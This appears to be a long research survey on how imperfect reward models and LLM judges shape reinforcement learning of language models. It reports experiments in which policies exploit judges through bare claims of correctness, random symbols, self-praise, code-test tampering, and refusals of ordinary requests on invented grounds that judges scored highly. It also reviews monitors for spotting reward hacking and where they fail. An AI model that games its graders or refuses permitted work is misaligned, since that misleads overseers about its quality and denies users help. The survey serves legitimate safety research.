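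Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the average variance. Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate judge can be arbitrarily slow, while training with a judge that orders almost every pair wrongly can be fast if that judge scores one good answer far above everything else.

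Third, a judge can separate one policy's answers well and another's barely, so the best judge depends on the policy. All three proofs assume exact gradients and very small steps. The second and third also assume that the policy has its own adjustable number for every possible answer, which a real language model does not have.

To test this, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, using the public reward model ArmoRM as the reference judge. They made one judge by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order, so it had 100% accuracy but a variance of only 0.111. Another judge, trained entirely on comparisons of the Pythia model's own answers, had a variance of 0.630 but ordered only 66% of pairs of those answers correctly.

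The perfectly accurate judge improved the policy more slowly than less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on an imperfect judge even worked better than training on the reference judge, whose variance was 0.256. Accuracy mattered more as training continued, because the gains from imperfect judges levelled off sooner and sometimes reversed.

After one pass, the gain in the reference score correlated at 0.83 with variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers, and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. The negative correlation comes from a small set of judges that included one designed to be accurate but slow. Razin and colleagues note that the relationship differs between sets of judges. They also prove that a perfectly accurate judge is always optimal for best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores.

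The main experiment used an algorithm that doesn't divide by the spread of each group's scores. GRPO does, so it would restore full-sized updates if a judge compressed all its scores equally, but it can't restore distinctions that the judge fails to make. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter judge that was accurate on a fixed test but gave nearly constant scores within every group examined. A 1.7-billion-parameter judge whose scores varied more trained the best policy, according to GPT-4o's scores on 100 held-out prompts. The difference in variation may explain this result, but it was checked on only eight groups of four answers per judge.

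More variation in a judge's scores helps only if it reflects quality. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) shows that reward models that seem perfect can give different scores to equally good answers. Tests that use only pairs with a clear winner can't detect these meaningless differences, but GRPO's rescaling can magnify them. In the paper's experiments, grouping similar scores into discrete levels reduced reward hacking and produced better policies.

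Some of a judge's errors speed up learning. Suppose an excellent answer has quality 1 and probability 0.01, a mediocre one has quality 0.6 and probability 0.5, and the rest have quality 0. The policy's average quality is then 0.31. In the model that Shang and colleagues study, the mediocre answer's logit rises at a rate of 0.145 and the excellent answer's at only 0.007, so the policy first moves towards the mediocre answer and can keep favouring it for a long time. If the judge wrongly scores the mediocre answer 0, that answer's logit falls and the excellent answer's rises at a rate of 0.010. This error helps the policy learn, but it would lower the judge's score on a test of accuracy.

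### What judge benchmarks predict

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compares judges' accuracy on a benchmark with the results of using them. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts covering factuality, mathematics, safety and three other areas. For most prompts, the judge must score the one correct answer above three wrong ones, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

In the first experiment, 113 reward models each chose among 16 answers from Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model. The reward models' benchmark scores predicted how well the chosen answers performed on seven standard tests, including mathematics, coding and factual questions. The correlation was 0.87. The benchmark and this task are similar, since both involve picking an answer from a small fixed set.

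They then used 17 of their own reward models to train Tulu with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older reinforcement learning algorithm. They measured quality as the average score over nine tests, and the policy scored 54.1 before PPO. The table groups the reward models by how closely they matched the policy. The last two columns use different sets of tests, so their values are comparable only within a column.

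| Reward models | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight built on Tulu, with matching prompts | 55.5–68.5 | 51.2–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| One more of the same kind | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Three poor ones of the same kind | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Two built on Tulu, with different prompts | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

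Among the eight reward models in the first row, benchmark scores spanned 13 points, but the policies trained on them differed by only 1.2 points. The best policy came from the reward model with the lowest benchmark score of the eight, 55.5. The correlation within this group is about −0.2, which is indistinguishable from zero with eight models. The benchmark did identify the poor reward models, some of which Malik and colleagues had deliberately trained on reversed preferences, so it works better for rejecting bad judges than for ranking good ones.

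The Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores and did best at choosing among 16 answers, but they barely improved the policy in training, even with a weaker KL penalty. Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model should come from the same model lineage as the policy. The evidence for this is fairly thin, because all three mismatched reward models started from the same Llama model. The training result for each reward model is from the best checkpoint across several settings, which hides any later decline. Reward models with similar reported results may therefore have differed in how much more optimisation they allowed before the policy got worse.

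Other benchmarks have been worse at predicting how reward models perform in use. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared the ranking of reward models on three benchmarks with their ranking in use. Its own benchmark did best, but the rank correlation was only 0.26 for best-of-n and 0.37 for PPO. These values are consistent with a comparison of just six reward models, and if that is how many were compared, chance could easily produce either value. The much higher best-of-n correlation in *RewardBench 2* comes from 113 models, including some very poor ones that are easy to tell apart.

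A better measure might weight mistakes by their effect on training. Shang and colleagues developed versions of accuracy that do this for a given starting policy. These usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy did, although the correlation was sometimes still weak. *R-Align* (2026) instead scores an LLM judge on whether it reached its verdicts for the right reasons. On one benchmark, that score had a correlation of 0.947 with the trained policies' performance, while verdict accuracy alone predicted performance weakly.

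A judge with lower benchmark accuracy has also trained better policies on some tasks. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) used a 72-billion-parameter LLM judge, helped by small programs, to score answers against a checklist written for each instruction. It compared this judge with two specialised reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, using each to label training data for the same 7-billion-parameter policy. The first three columns show accuracy on the original RewardBench, and the last four show how the policies performed.

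| Judge | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | FollowBench | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | – | – | 71.4 | 78.1 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Skywork | 89.9 | 93.0 | 98.1 | 69.5 | 82.0 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM | 76.8 | 90.5 | 97.3 | 70.4 | 83.5 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
| Checklist | 80.7 | 71.4 | 88.5 | 75.3 | 84.1 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

FollowBench and InFoBench test whether an answer meets the detailed requirements in an instruction, and the checklist policy did best on both. Skywork's policy did best on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, which compare answers to more general requests. The checklist judge was therefore a better reward signal for following instructions, but not for every kind of quality. On RewardBench, the checklist judge was weakest on safety, which none of the four tests above is designed to measure.

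A language model wrote the training checklists using answers of varying quality, but it wrote the RewardBench checklists from the prompt alone, so RewardBench tested a weaker version of the judge. This difference doesn't explain the result, because a policy trained with prompt-only checklists still scored 72.8 on FollowBench and 84.3 on InFoBench, higher than the policies trained with either reward model. The judge's size doesn't explain it either, because the same 72-billion-parameter judge without a checklist produced a policy that scored only 70.3 and 76.1.

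The policy was trained with DPO on a fixed set of answer pairs that the judges had labelled in advance, so it could not write new answers and learn from the checklist judge's scores. The experiment shows that a judge with lower benchmark accuracy can supply more useful labels, but a policy trained on repeated scoring of its new answers might still have found ones that the checklist judge overrates.

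## Which flaws in a judge a policy finds, and how soon

A flaw in a judge affects training only if the policy writes answers that trigger it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two conditions in a measure called exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat{p} \times \text{FPR}$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers sampled per training step, $\hat{p}$ is the share of the starting policy's answers that follow a given pattern, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate for that pattern. Exposure is the expected number of rewards the pattern earns per step at the start of training.

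With 256 samples per step, a pattern that the policy produces 2% of the time and the judge accepts 61% of the time earns about 3.1 rewards per step. A pattern that the policy produces 1% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of the time earns about 2.3. The policy should exploit the more common pattern first because it earns more rewards, even though the rarer one fools the judge more reliably.

### Predicting the first exploit

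Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on maths problems. An LLM judge compared each answer with the correct one, and its verdict was the only reward. They studied 14 patterns of worthless answer that judges sometimes accept, such as a lone symbol, random characters or a bare claim to be correct. Before training, they measured how often each of seven judges accepted each pattern and how often the starting policy produced it. They measured quality by whether the final answer was correct, using a rule-based checker hidden from the policy.

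The policy produced these patterns naturally in only 19 of 174,760 answers, so Lyu and colleagues seeded them by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, some of which they had replaced with the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They rotated these percentages across three starting policies so that every pattern appeared at every percentage. This separates the effect of how often the policy writes a pattern from the effect of how often the judge accepts it.

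The policy exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs, which lasted 300 steps each and included three unseeded controls. In all 12, the pattern it exploited first had the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only six of the 12 and was the most common in only two.

This result is less decisive than it seems, because the 12 runs share three starting policies. False-positive rate alone also separated exploited patterns from unexploited ones nearly as well as exposure did. In the runs with the four main judges, an exploited pattern ranked above an unexploited one 97.4% of the time by exposure and 93.7% of the time by false-positive rate.

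Six further runs provide a better test, each with its own starting policy seeded with two patterns that together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. The policy wrote one pattern more often, but the judge accepted the other at a higher rate. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in all six runs, while the false-positive rate was wrong in four and frequency was wrong in the other two. Lyu and colleagues trained only starting policies for which the predictions clearly differed, so these runs don't show how well exposure predicts the first exploit when two patterns have similar exposure.

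Exposure also predicts timing. In the main runs, the first exploit took hold at roughly step

$$t \approx \frac{281}{\text{exposure}^{1.03}}$$

so doubling the exposure about halves the wait. An exposure of 3.1 gives step 88. In the six two-pattern runs, exploitation began between steps 40 and 60, about a third sooner than predicted. These onsets still fell inside the 90% prediction windows, but the windows were wide, running from step 44 to step 153 in one case.

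Exposure doesn't predict which pattern the policy ends up with. In three of the six runs with two patterns, the policy later switched from the pattern it exploited first to the other one, which the judge accepted more often in all three cases. Once most answers in a group follow a pattern with a 61% acceptance rate, answers that follow a pattern with a 90% rate tend to score above the group average, as long as the policy still writes them occasionally.

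When Lyu and colleagues repeated two runs but automatically rejected the pattern that had originally dominated, the policy exploited a different pattern only 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 steps later in the other.

### Exploits without seeding

The unseeded controls showed no exploitation in 300 steps, even though they used the most vulnerable judge. At natural rates, the combined exposure of all 14 patterns would have been below 0.03 even if the judge had accepted every instance. The timing formula would then predict the first exploit at around step 11,000.

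That figure extrapolates the formula far beyond its data, and rare patterns can probably take hold much sooner. In runs described in *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), Prime Intellect secretly rewarded a 1-billion-parameter model for using an arbitrary word in its stories. A word that initially appeared in 7.8% of stories was in half of them after 11 steps, and one that initially appeared in 0.31% took 45 steps. The second word started out 25 times less common but took only about four times as long, as expected if a rewarded pattern grows exponentially.

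With 128 samples per step, the rarer word had an exposure of only 0.4. Lyu and colleagues saw no exploitation at exposures below 1.92 in their main runs, but Prime Intellect used a learning rate 100 times higher. An exposure that is safe in one training run may therefore be unsafe in another.

Policies have also exploited naturally occurring flaws in real judges. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with a judge fine-tuned to check maths answers. After about 450 steps, this judge's scores rose sharply and diverged from those of GPT-4o, the reference judge. They saw no such divergence when they trained with the same judge before fine-tuning, although it was less accurate on a fixed test.

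Lyu and colleagues used their seeded policies to compare the same two judges. On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one. The fine-tuned judge accepted one of the patterns 63% of the time and another 61%, compared with 13% and 37% for the original. The judges used different prompts, so fine-tuning may not explain the whole difference.

Contaminated training data could also teach a policy exploits before reinforcement learning begins. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez, 2026) found that in a task where models could tamper with the tests, 1% contamination in the fine-tuning data was enough for exploits to resurface during reinforcement learning.

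Measuring exposure in advance requires knowing which patterns to look for and seeing them often enough to count. A pattern that never appears in 4,000 samples could still make up about 0.07% of answers. EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* estimates how often rarer coding exploits occur by starting the model's reasoning with text that leads towards them. At the first checkpoint, the estimate was about 100,000 times too low. Most early exploits contained no reasoning about exploits, so the model seems to have found them by accident, and the method missed those cases. The trend in the estimates did predict which exploits the model would learn, but the test was easy because it mostly compared models trained on exploits with models that weren't.

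### Why prompt difficulty matters

Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation only on hard prompts, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy prompts, which it had solved five to seven times, even patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 did not spread. Of 12 pairs of runs that differed only in their prompts, seven showed exploitation of the judge on the hard set but not the easy set, and none showed the reverse.

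GRPO's comparison of answers within a group explains much of this. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of the eight answers in a group, each accepted answer receives an advantage of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of answers to hard prompts and 64% of answers to easy ones. An accepted exploit therefore has an advantage of 1.87 on a hard prompt ($q = 0.2$) and 0.70 on an easy one ($q = 0.64$), so it counts more than two and a half times as much on the hard prompt.

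Rejections widen the gap, because a rejected answer receives −0.47 on the hard prompt and −1.25 on the easy one. A pattern accepted 61% of the time therefore has an average advantage per attempt of +0.96 on the hard prompt and −0.06 on the easy one. Training discourages the pattern on easy prompts because the policy's ordinary answers do slightly better.

A pattern becomes more common on average only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the policy's answers overall. This explains the one failed prediction among the four runs in which Lyu and colleagues blocked a pattern. Based on exposure, the pattern expected to spread had a 30% acceptance rate, but the judge accepted 26% of all answers, so the pattern had almost no advantage and never spread. A score that multiplies a pattern's frequency by its expected advantage separated exploited from unexploited patterns better than exposure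 did (99.3% against 97.4%).

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) links GRPO's division by the standard deviation to a bias towards very hard and very easy prompts. Without that division, an accepted exploit would still be worth more on the hard prompt (about 0.80) than on the easy one (about 0.36).

The problems in the hard and easy sets also came from different sources, so difficulty may not be the only cause. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, isolated the supply of legitimate rewards more directly. They trained models that could rewrite the tests used to grade their code, a form of tampering that involves no learned judge. The models turned to rewriting the tests sooner when Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update, and sooner still when the limit was lower.

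Very easy tasks can also encourage exploitation if the exploit earns a separate bonus. When Prime Intellect added its hidden word bonus to a task score, the word appeared in half of the answers after 38 steps if the task was almost impossible, 47 to 51 if it was trivial, and 58 to 77 if the model could gradually improve. With a trivial task, every answer gets full marks, so only the bonus varies. In the maths experiment, by contrast, an accepted exploit earns the same reward as a correct answer, so the model gains little from exploiting when most of its answers are already correct.

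The order of prompts also affects how soon exploitation sets in. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) analysed 325 coding runs in *SimHack* and found that starting with easy problems brought exploitation on sooner than many other orders did. They suggest that this order concentrates the hard problems late in training, when few correct solutions compete with the exploits. Sampling more answers per prompt could also bring exploitation forward. However, policies that exploited the tests more often at the start didn't always reach widespread exploitation sooner, so the initial rate isn't enough to predict when it will become widespread if other parts of training differ.

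### Adding a known bias to a judge

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted flaws in the judge instead of patterns in the policy. Their test environment, CHERRL, calculates the proxy score as

$$r = r_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b$$

where $r_{\text{clean}}$ is an LLM judge's ordinary rubric score and $b$ is 1 if a second judge detects a chosen feature and 0 otherwise. The clean score serves as the measure of quality. In a small check, it differed from the researchers' own scores by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1, though it may have biases of its own.

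Wang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with GRPO on instruction following (VerInstruct) and medical questions (HealthBench). Each run rewarded one of four features: particular words, a warm tone, self-praise or a fixed layout. They counted exploitation as starting at the step when the proxy score had diverged from the clean score and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers.

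| Task | Rewarded feature | Onset (step) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed layout | 301 | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
| VerInstruct | Warm tone | None | – |
| HealthBench | Warm tone | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| HealthBench | Fixed layout | None | – |

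Exploiting the judge's biases reduced quality on separate tests. On the HealthBench test, the policy started at 42.8 and reached 47.4 when trained on the clean score, but it fell to 36.1 when the judge rewarded self-praise. When it exploited the other two biases, it reached 43.2 and 44.4, only part of the improvement from clean training.

The odds ratio in the table measures whether the feature tends to occur in successful answers during the first 60 steps. Suppose 20% of successful answers contain self-praise, compared with 30% of unsuccessful ones. The odds are 0.25 and 0.43, which gives a ratio of 0.58. When the ratio is above 1, the feature is more common in successful answers. Wang and colleagues argue that training then reinforces the feature along with the good answers, so the policy discovers the bias sooner.

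Within each task, biases with higher odds ratios had earlier onsets. This order would occur in both tasks by chance only once in 36 times, but each task has just three biases.

Wang and colleagues also report that the relationship held when they changed the size of the bonus, but their figures don't support this. They varied the bonus for the fixed layout on VerInstruct and for particular words on HealthBench. The layout bias always emerged later, so it should have had the lower odds ratio. Instead, it had the higher ratio in five of six comparisons, which covered three bonus sizes and two ways of measuring the ratio. The difference in tasks may explain this, but the odds ratio would then be a poor guide to when biases emerge across tasks.

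How quickly a policy amplifies a bias after discovering it varies by feature. The frequency of most features rose by at least 40% within 100 steps of onset, but the fixed layout spread much more slowly. When Wang and colleagues directly asked the untrained policy to produce each feature, it succeeded only 66% of the time with the layout, compared with at least 95% for the other three. The layout probably spread slowly because it was hard for the policy to write.

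The size of the bonus affected discovery more than amplification. Raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 moved the onset for particular words on HealthBench from step 133 to step 70, but the fixed layout took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of high-scoring answers whatever the bonus. This may be partly because GRPO divides by the standard deviation within a group, which largely cancels the bonus's size once the bonus accounts for most of the group's variation.

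### Spotting the onset in training logs

Wang and colleagues also built an agent that searches training logs for the point where exploitation begins. The agent is given the prompts, rubrics, answers and proxy scores, but not the clean scores or the planted bias. It compares early and late answers, picks out a feature the policy may have started to exploit, measures how often that feature appears, and then searches the steps where the frequency rises.

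The best version's estimates missed the reference ranges by a total of 11 steps across the six runs with exploitation, compared with 80 steps for a general coding agent using the same language model. Two simpler monitors, which checked a fixed sample of answers without comparing steps, raised no alert in three of the six runs.

The agent was better at finding when exploitation began than at identifying the bias. For the warm-tone bias, one version of the agent blamed padding with commentary and another blamed verbosity, but their onset estimates were only 7 and 15 steps late. The evaluation left out the two runs without exploitation, so it doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

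*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves a limit on this kind of monitoring. Prompts, answers and the judge's verdicts alone can't show whether the judge accepts wrong answers, because the record would look the same if those answers were right. The agent avoids this limit by using its own knowledge of what good answers look like, so it could miss an exploit that relies on a blind spot it shares with the judge.

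### Exposure and the odds ratio compared

Both accounts trace exploitation to things the policy already does. Wang and colleagues suggest that the two biases without an onset rewarded features too rare for the policy to discover in time. Low exposure would also predict this. But the odds ratio doesn't account for frequency, so a feature found in one answer in 10,000 can have the same odds ratio as one found in a third of them. Exposure doesn't measure whether a feature tends to accompany good answers, and neither measure predicts how fast an exploit will spread after onset.

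In the maths experiment, the patterns replaced the answer, so they never appeared in a correct answer. All 14 had an odds ratio of zero, so the ratio can't explain why the policy exploited some and not others. In CHERRL, the bonus applies whenever the second judge detects the feature, so exposure depends almost entirely on frequency. Counting each feature in the early logs of all eight runs would show whether frequency alone predicts the onsets.

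Moya and colleagues' theory has room for both accounts. Let $p_H$ be the probability of an exploit, $p_G$ that of a correct answer, $p$ their sum, and $h$ the share of accepted answers that are exploits. Let $s_H$, $s_G$ and $s_N$ be the directions in which changing the policy's weights most increases the log-probability of exploits, correct answers and rejected answers. In an idealised version of training,

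$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_H}{p_G} = p(1-p)\left[\,h\,\|s_H - s_G\|^2 + (s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N)\right]$$

The term containing $h$ grows with the share of rewards that already goes to exploits, which is roughly what exposure measures. The other term is positive when learning to prefer correct answers over rejected ones also makes exploits more likely relative to correct answers. A high odds ratio may indicate this, but only loosely, because an answer in CHERRL can be both good and full of self-praise.

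A direct test would be to seed the same feature at the same rate in two copies of a policy, mostly in good answers in one copy and mostly in poor answers in the other. If exposure alone predicts onset, both copies should start exploiting the judge at about the same step. If the odds ratio also matters, the copy with the feature mostly in good answers should start sooner.

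## Whether reasoning judges and written rubrics hold up better

Most of the judges in the experiments so far were small or old, or had flaws that the researchers planted. A developer could argue that policies exploited these judges because they were weak, and that a judge that reasons before it scores, or checks answers against written criteria, would leave much less to exploit. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 support part of this argument.

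### Judges that reason before they score

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used a design close to that of Gao and colleagues. Their reference judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. It produced about 164,000 scores from 0 to 9, and the researchers fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models to predict those scores. They then trained three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters against these smaller judges. As training went on, the reference judge scored each policy's answers to 1,000 new prompts.

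Some of the smaller judges gave a score without reasoning first. They ranged from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, and policies exploited them at every size. The training judge's score climbed, in most runs to the maximum of 9, while the reference judge's score rose and then fell. With larger judges, the fall generally came later and the peak was higher. Liu and colleagues also tried KL penalties of four strengths with the 14-billion-parameter judge, and none prevented the fall.

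Other judges wrote out their reasoning before giving a score. They first learned to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning and scores, a process called distillation. Reinforcement learning then rewarded them for scores close to the reference judge's. After distillation alone, 5–10% of their verdicts were malformed, and reinforcement learning mostly fixed this.

Policies trained against the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges also scored higher and higher with the reference judge, which counts as improvement under the usual two-judge check. But when Liu and colleagues read about a hundred answers from a Llama 3.1 8B policy trained against the 4-billion-parameter judge, they found that it had learned to consistently decline the user's request on invented grounds and then vouch for its own refusal.

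The judges' instructions already said to treat answers crafted to win a high score as very poor. Liu and colleagues rewrote the reference judge's instructions several times to target this pattern, but the judge still failed to detect it. GPT-4.1, which they used to compare answers on the second version of the Arena-Hard benchmark, also failed to detect it. The policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and just below OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. It scored 39.1% on the harder technical questions. The other two policies scored lower on the benchmark.

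The reference judge's scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps and then jumped, as we would expect if the policies had just discovered a strategy that worked. The slow early rise could have been real improvement, but nobody checked it against human ratings.

### Why the reference judge missed the exploit

Liu and colleagues varied the judge to find out what caused the difference. The table shows how closely each judge agreed with the reference judge on ordinary answers, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

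| Training judge | Agreement | Policies' scores with the reference judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rise, then fall |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Rise, then fall |
| 8B, reasoning, no distillation | 86.0 | Rise, then fall |
| 8B, brief reasoning | 79.9 | Severe decline |
| 8B, medium reasoning | 86.0 | Better, but below long reasoning on average |
| 4B, long reasoning | 85.9 | Keep rising |
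| 8B, long reasoning | 89.3 | Keep rising |

Agreement with the reference judge doesn't explain these results. The judge with rubrics had the highest agreement, yet the reference judge's scores for its policies still fell. Three judges had an agreement of about 86, but their policies had three different outcomes. Both judges whose policies' scores kept rising had learned to imitate the reference judge's long reasoning. A 1.7-billion-parameter judge had learned this too, but its policies' scores fell, though less severely than those of policies trained without reasoning.

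Liu and colleagues conclude that a training judge is more effective when it has access to the reference judge's reasoning. Such access does lead to higher scores from the reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, but that may not mean better answers. Policies exploited training judges both with and without this access, but the reference judge's score fell only for those without it. A likelier explanation is that a judge trained on the reference judge's reasoning also learns its errors, so an exploit that works on one works on the other. A judge trained only on scores makes more errors of its own, and the reference judge gives lower scores to answers that exploit them.

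Copying can't fully explain the mistake, because GPT-4.1 also made it and was not the model that the judges imitated. But GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b come from the same company, so another developer's model might not have made the same mistake.

Having judges compare pairs of answers didn't help either. Liu and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter judges to do this, and rewarded each answer by the share of its group that it beat. The reasoning judge picked the same winner as the reference judge 94.8% of the time, versus 90.0% for the judge without reasoning. The policy trained against the reasoning judge scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the technical questions, almost level with o3. Its answers included praise of their own quality and misstated what the user had asked for. Comparing pairs also made training about six times slower.

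Agreement with a stronger judge is therefore not evidence of quality when the two judges share a flaw. In this case the failure was nearly total, since a policy that refused ordinary requests looked like one of the best writers available. The failure was easy to find by reading the answers.

### Stronger judges on problems with known answers

School mathematics allows a more direct test because a program can check the answers without a reference judge. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters with a judge that saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. The table shows the runs with judges from the Qwen2.5 family. The false-positive rates use a threshold at which the judge initially accepted 80% of correct answers.

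| Policy | Judge | False-positive rate, start | False-positive rate, steps 101–150 | Accuracy, start | Accuracy, step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 1.5B | 45% | 99% | 33% | 9% |
| 0.5B | 3B | 27% | 86% | 33% | 25% |
| 0.5B | 7B | 16% | 47% | 33% | 33% |
| 1.5B | 1.5B | 56% | 98% | 61% | 43% |
| 1.5B | 3B | 36% | 78% | 61% | 59% |
| 1.5B | 7B | 22% | 54% | 61% | 61% |

Larger judges did less harm, and the 7-billion-parameter judge had no effect that Wang could detect, good or bad. Across all 12 pairings of policy and judge, average accuracy never rose more than 4 percentage points above its starting level, which is about one standard error. When Wang rewarded correct answers directly, the larger policy gained 5.4 points. The smaller one gained 2.2, which is indistinguishable from zero, so the judges may not be the reason it failed to improve.

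Most of the wrong answers that fooled the judges were fluent solutions. The 7-billion-parameter judge accepted one in which only the final sum was wrong. A person skimming a hundred of these would probably miss many errors, but the refusals Liu and colleagues found were obvious.

A judge's size also doesn't reliably predict how well it resists exploitation. Late in training, three judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters from different families accepted between 47% and 89% of the smaller policy's wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which judges that were at most 81% accurate made a policy worse than when it started, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. The developer is right that better judges do less damage. But Wang's models were small, and none of the judges was good enough to show how much a policy gains once its judge stops doing damage.

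### Judge errors and rubric omissions

Rubrics break the judge's task into narrower questions. Wang and colleagues, who planted biases in a rubric judge, describe its score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise, and define reward hacking as growth in the bias. That bias can arise because the judge credits a criterion the answer doesn't meet, or because the rubric leaves out something that matters, even if the judge applies every criterion correctly.

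*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at the data company Scale AI, measures these two sources separately. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or gpt-oss-120b as the judge. Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b as their reference.

The check used a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which come from three different companies. On answers from the untrained policy, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while gpt-oss-120b agreed on 92% in both fields.

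Their main measure is the exploitation rate, the share of newly credited criteria that the panel rejects. For a criterion with weight $w$, let $N$ be 1 if the training judge credits it now but did not do so at the previous checkpoint, 25 steps earlier. Let $J$ be 1 if all three panel members reject it. Both are 0 otherwise. Summing over all criteria and prompts,

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w \, N J}{\sum w \, N}$$

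If the judge newly credits all three criteria in the bread rubric, with weights of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3, and the whole panel rejects the second, the rate is 0.7 out of 2.0, or 35%. Counting only new credits excludes errors the judge already made when grading the untrained policy.

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. The problem isn't limited to small policies, since policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters trained against the weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, showed the same rise of about 25 percentage points in medicine.

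The rate could rise even if the policy were learning no new exploits. The policy writes fresh answers at every checkpoint, so some criteria gain credit by chance while others lose it. As real improvements run out, these chance errors make up more of the new credits. But they would not make the answers worse, so they don't explain why HealthBench scores fell. Under the weak judge, the policy's score rose from 21.4 to a peak of 29.3 at step 200, then fell to 27.7 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain. Under the strong judge, it reached 31.9 at step 350 and was still 31.6 at step 450.

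The two judges made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions, but GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion (36% of mistakes), treated something implied or missing as stated (35%), or accepted a loosely related point (29%).

To check the panel's reliability, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models' judgments with those of medical and science experts on about 3,200 criteria in each field, using a 0–100 measure that gives passes and fails equal weight. The panel members scored 79 to 81 and gpt-oss-120b scored 80, while GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. Four to six points on this fixed test separated a judge that the policy increasingly exploited from one that it exploited at a steady rate.

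Those experts graded answers from older GPT-4 models, so the comparison doesn't validate the panel on optimised answers. Mahmoud and colleagues describe their exploitation rates as lower bounds, because a credit counts as wrong only if all three panel members reject it. But the panel sometimes unanimously rejects a criterion that an expert would accept, so the true rate could also be lower than reported.

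### A stopping signal without a second judge

The exploitation rate requires verdicts from three expensive models at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which uses only the policy's own probabilities. They add the rubric to the prompt, sample answers, and compare how likely the policy is to write those same answers with and without the rubric:

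$$\Delta = \text{average per token of} \; \big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi(y \mid x, \text{rubric})\big]$$

Here $y$ is an answer written with access to the rubric, and a token is a word or part of a word. If the policy gives a typical token a probability of 0.60 with the rubric and 0.45 without it, the gap is $\ln(0.45/0.60)$, or about −0.29. The gap approaches zero as the policy learns to write the same answers without the rubric as it would with it.

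The method depends on those rubric-guided answers being good, and the panel scored them highly. In medicine, even the untrained policy scored 0.75 out of 1 when it was given the rubric. After training against the weak judge, its best score without the rubric was about 0.38. The rubric-guided answers stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout the medical run, so the gap did not close merely because those answers got worse.

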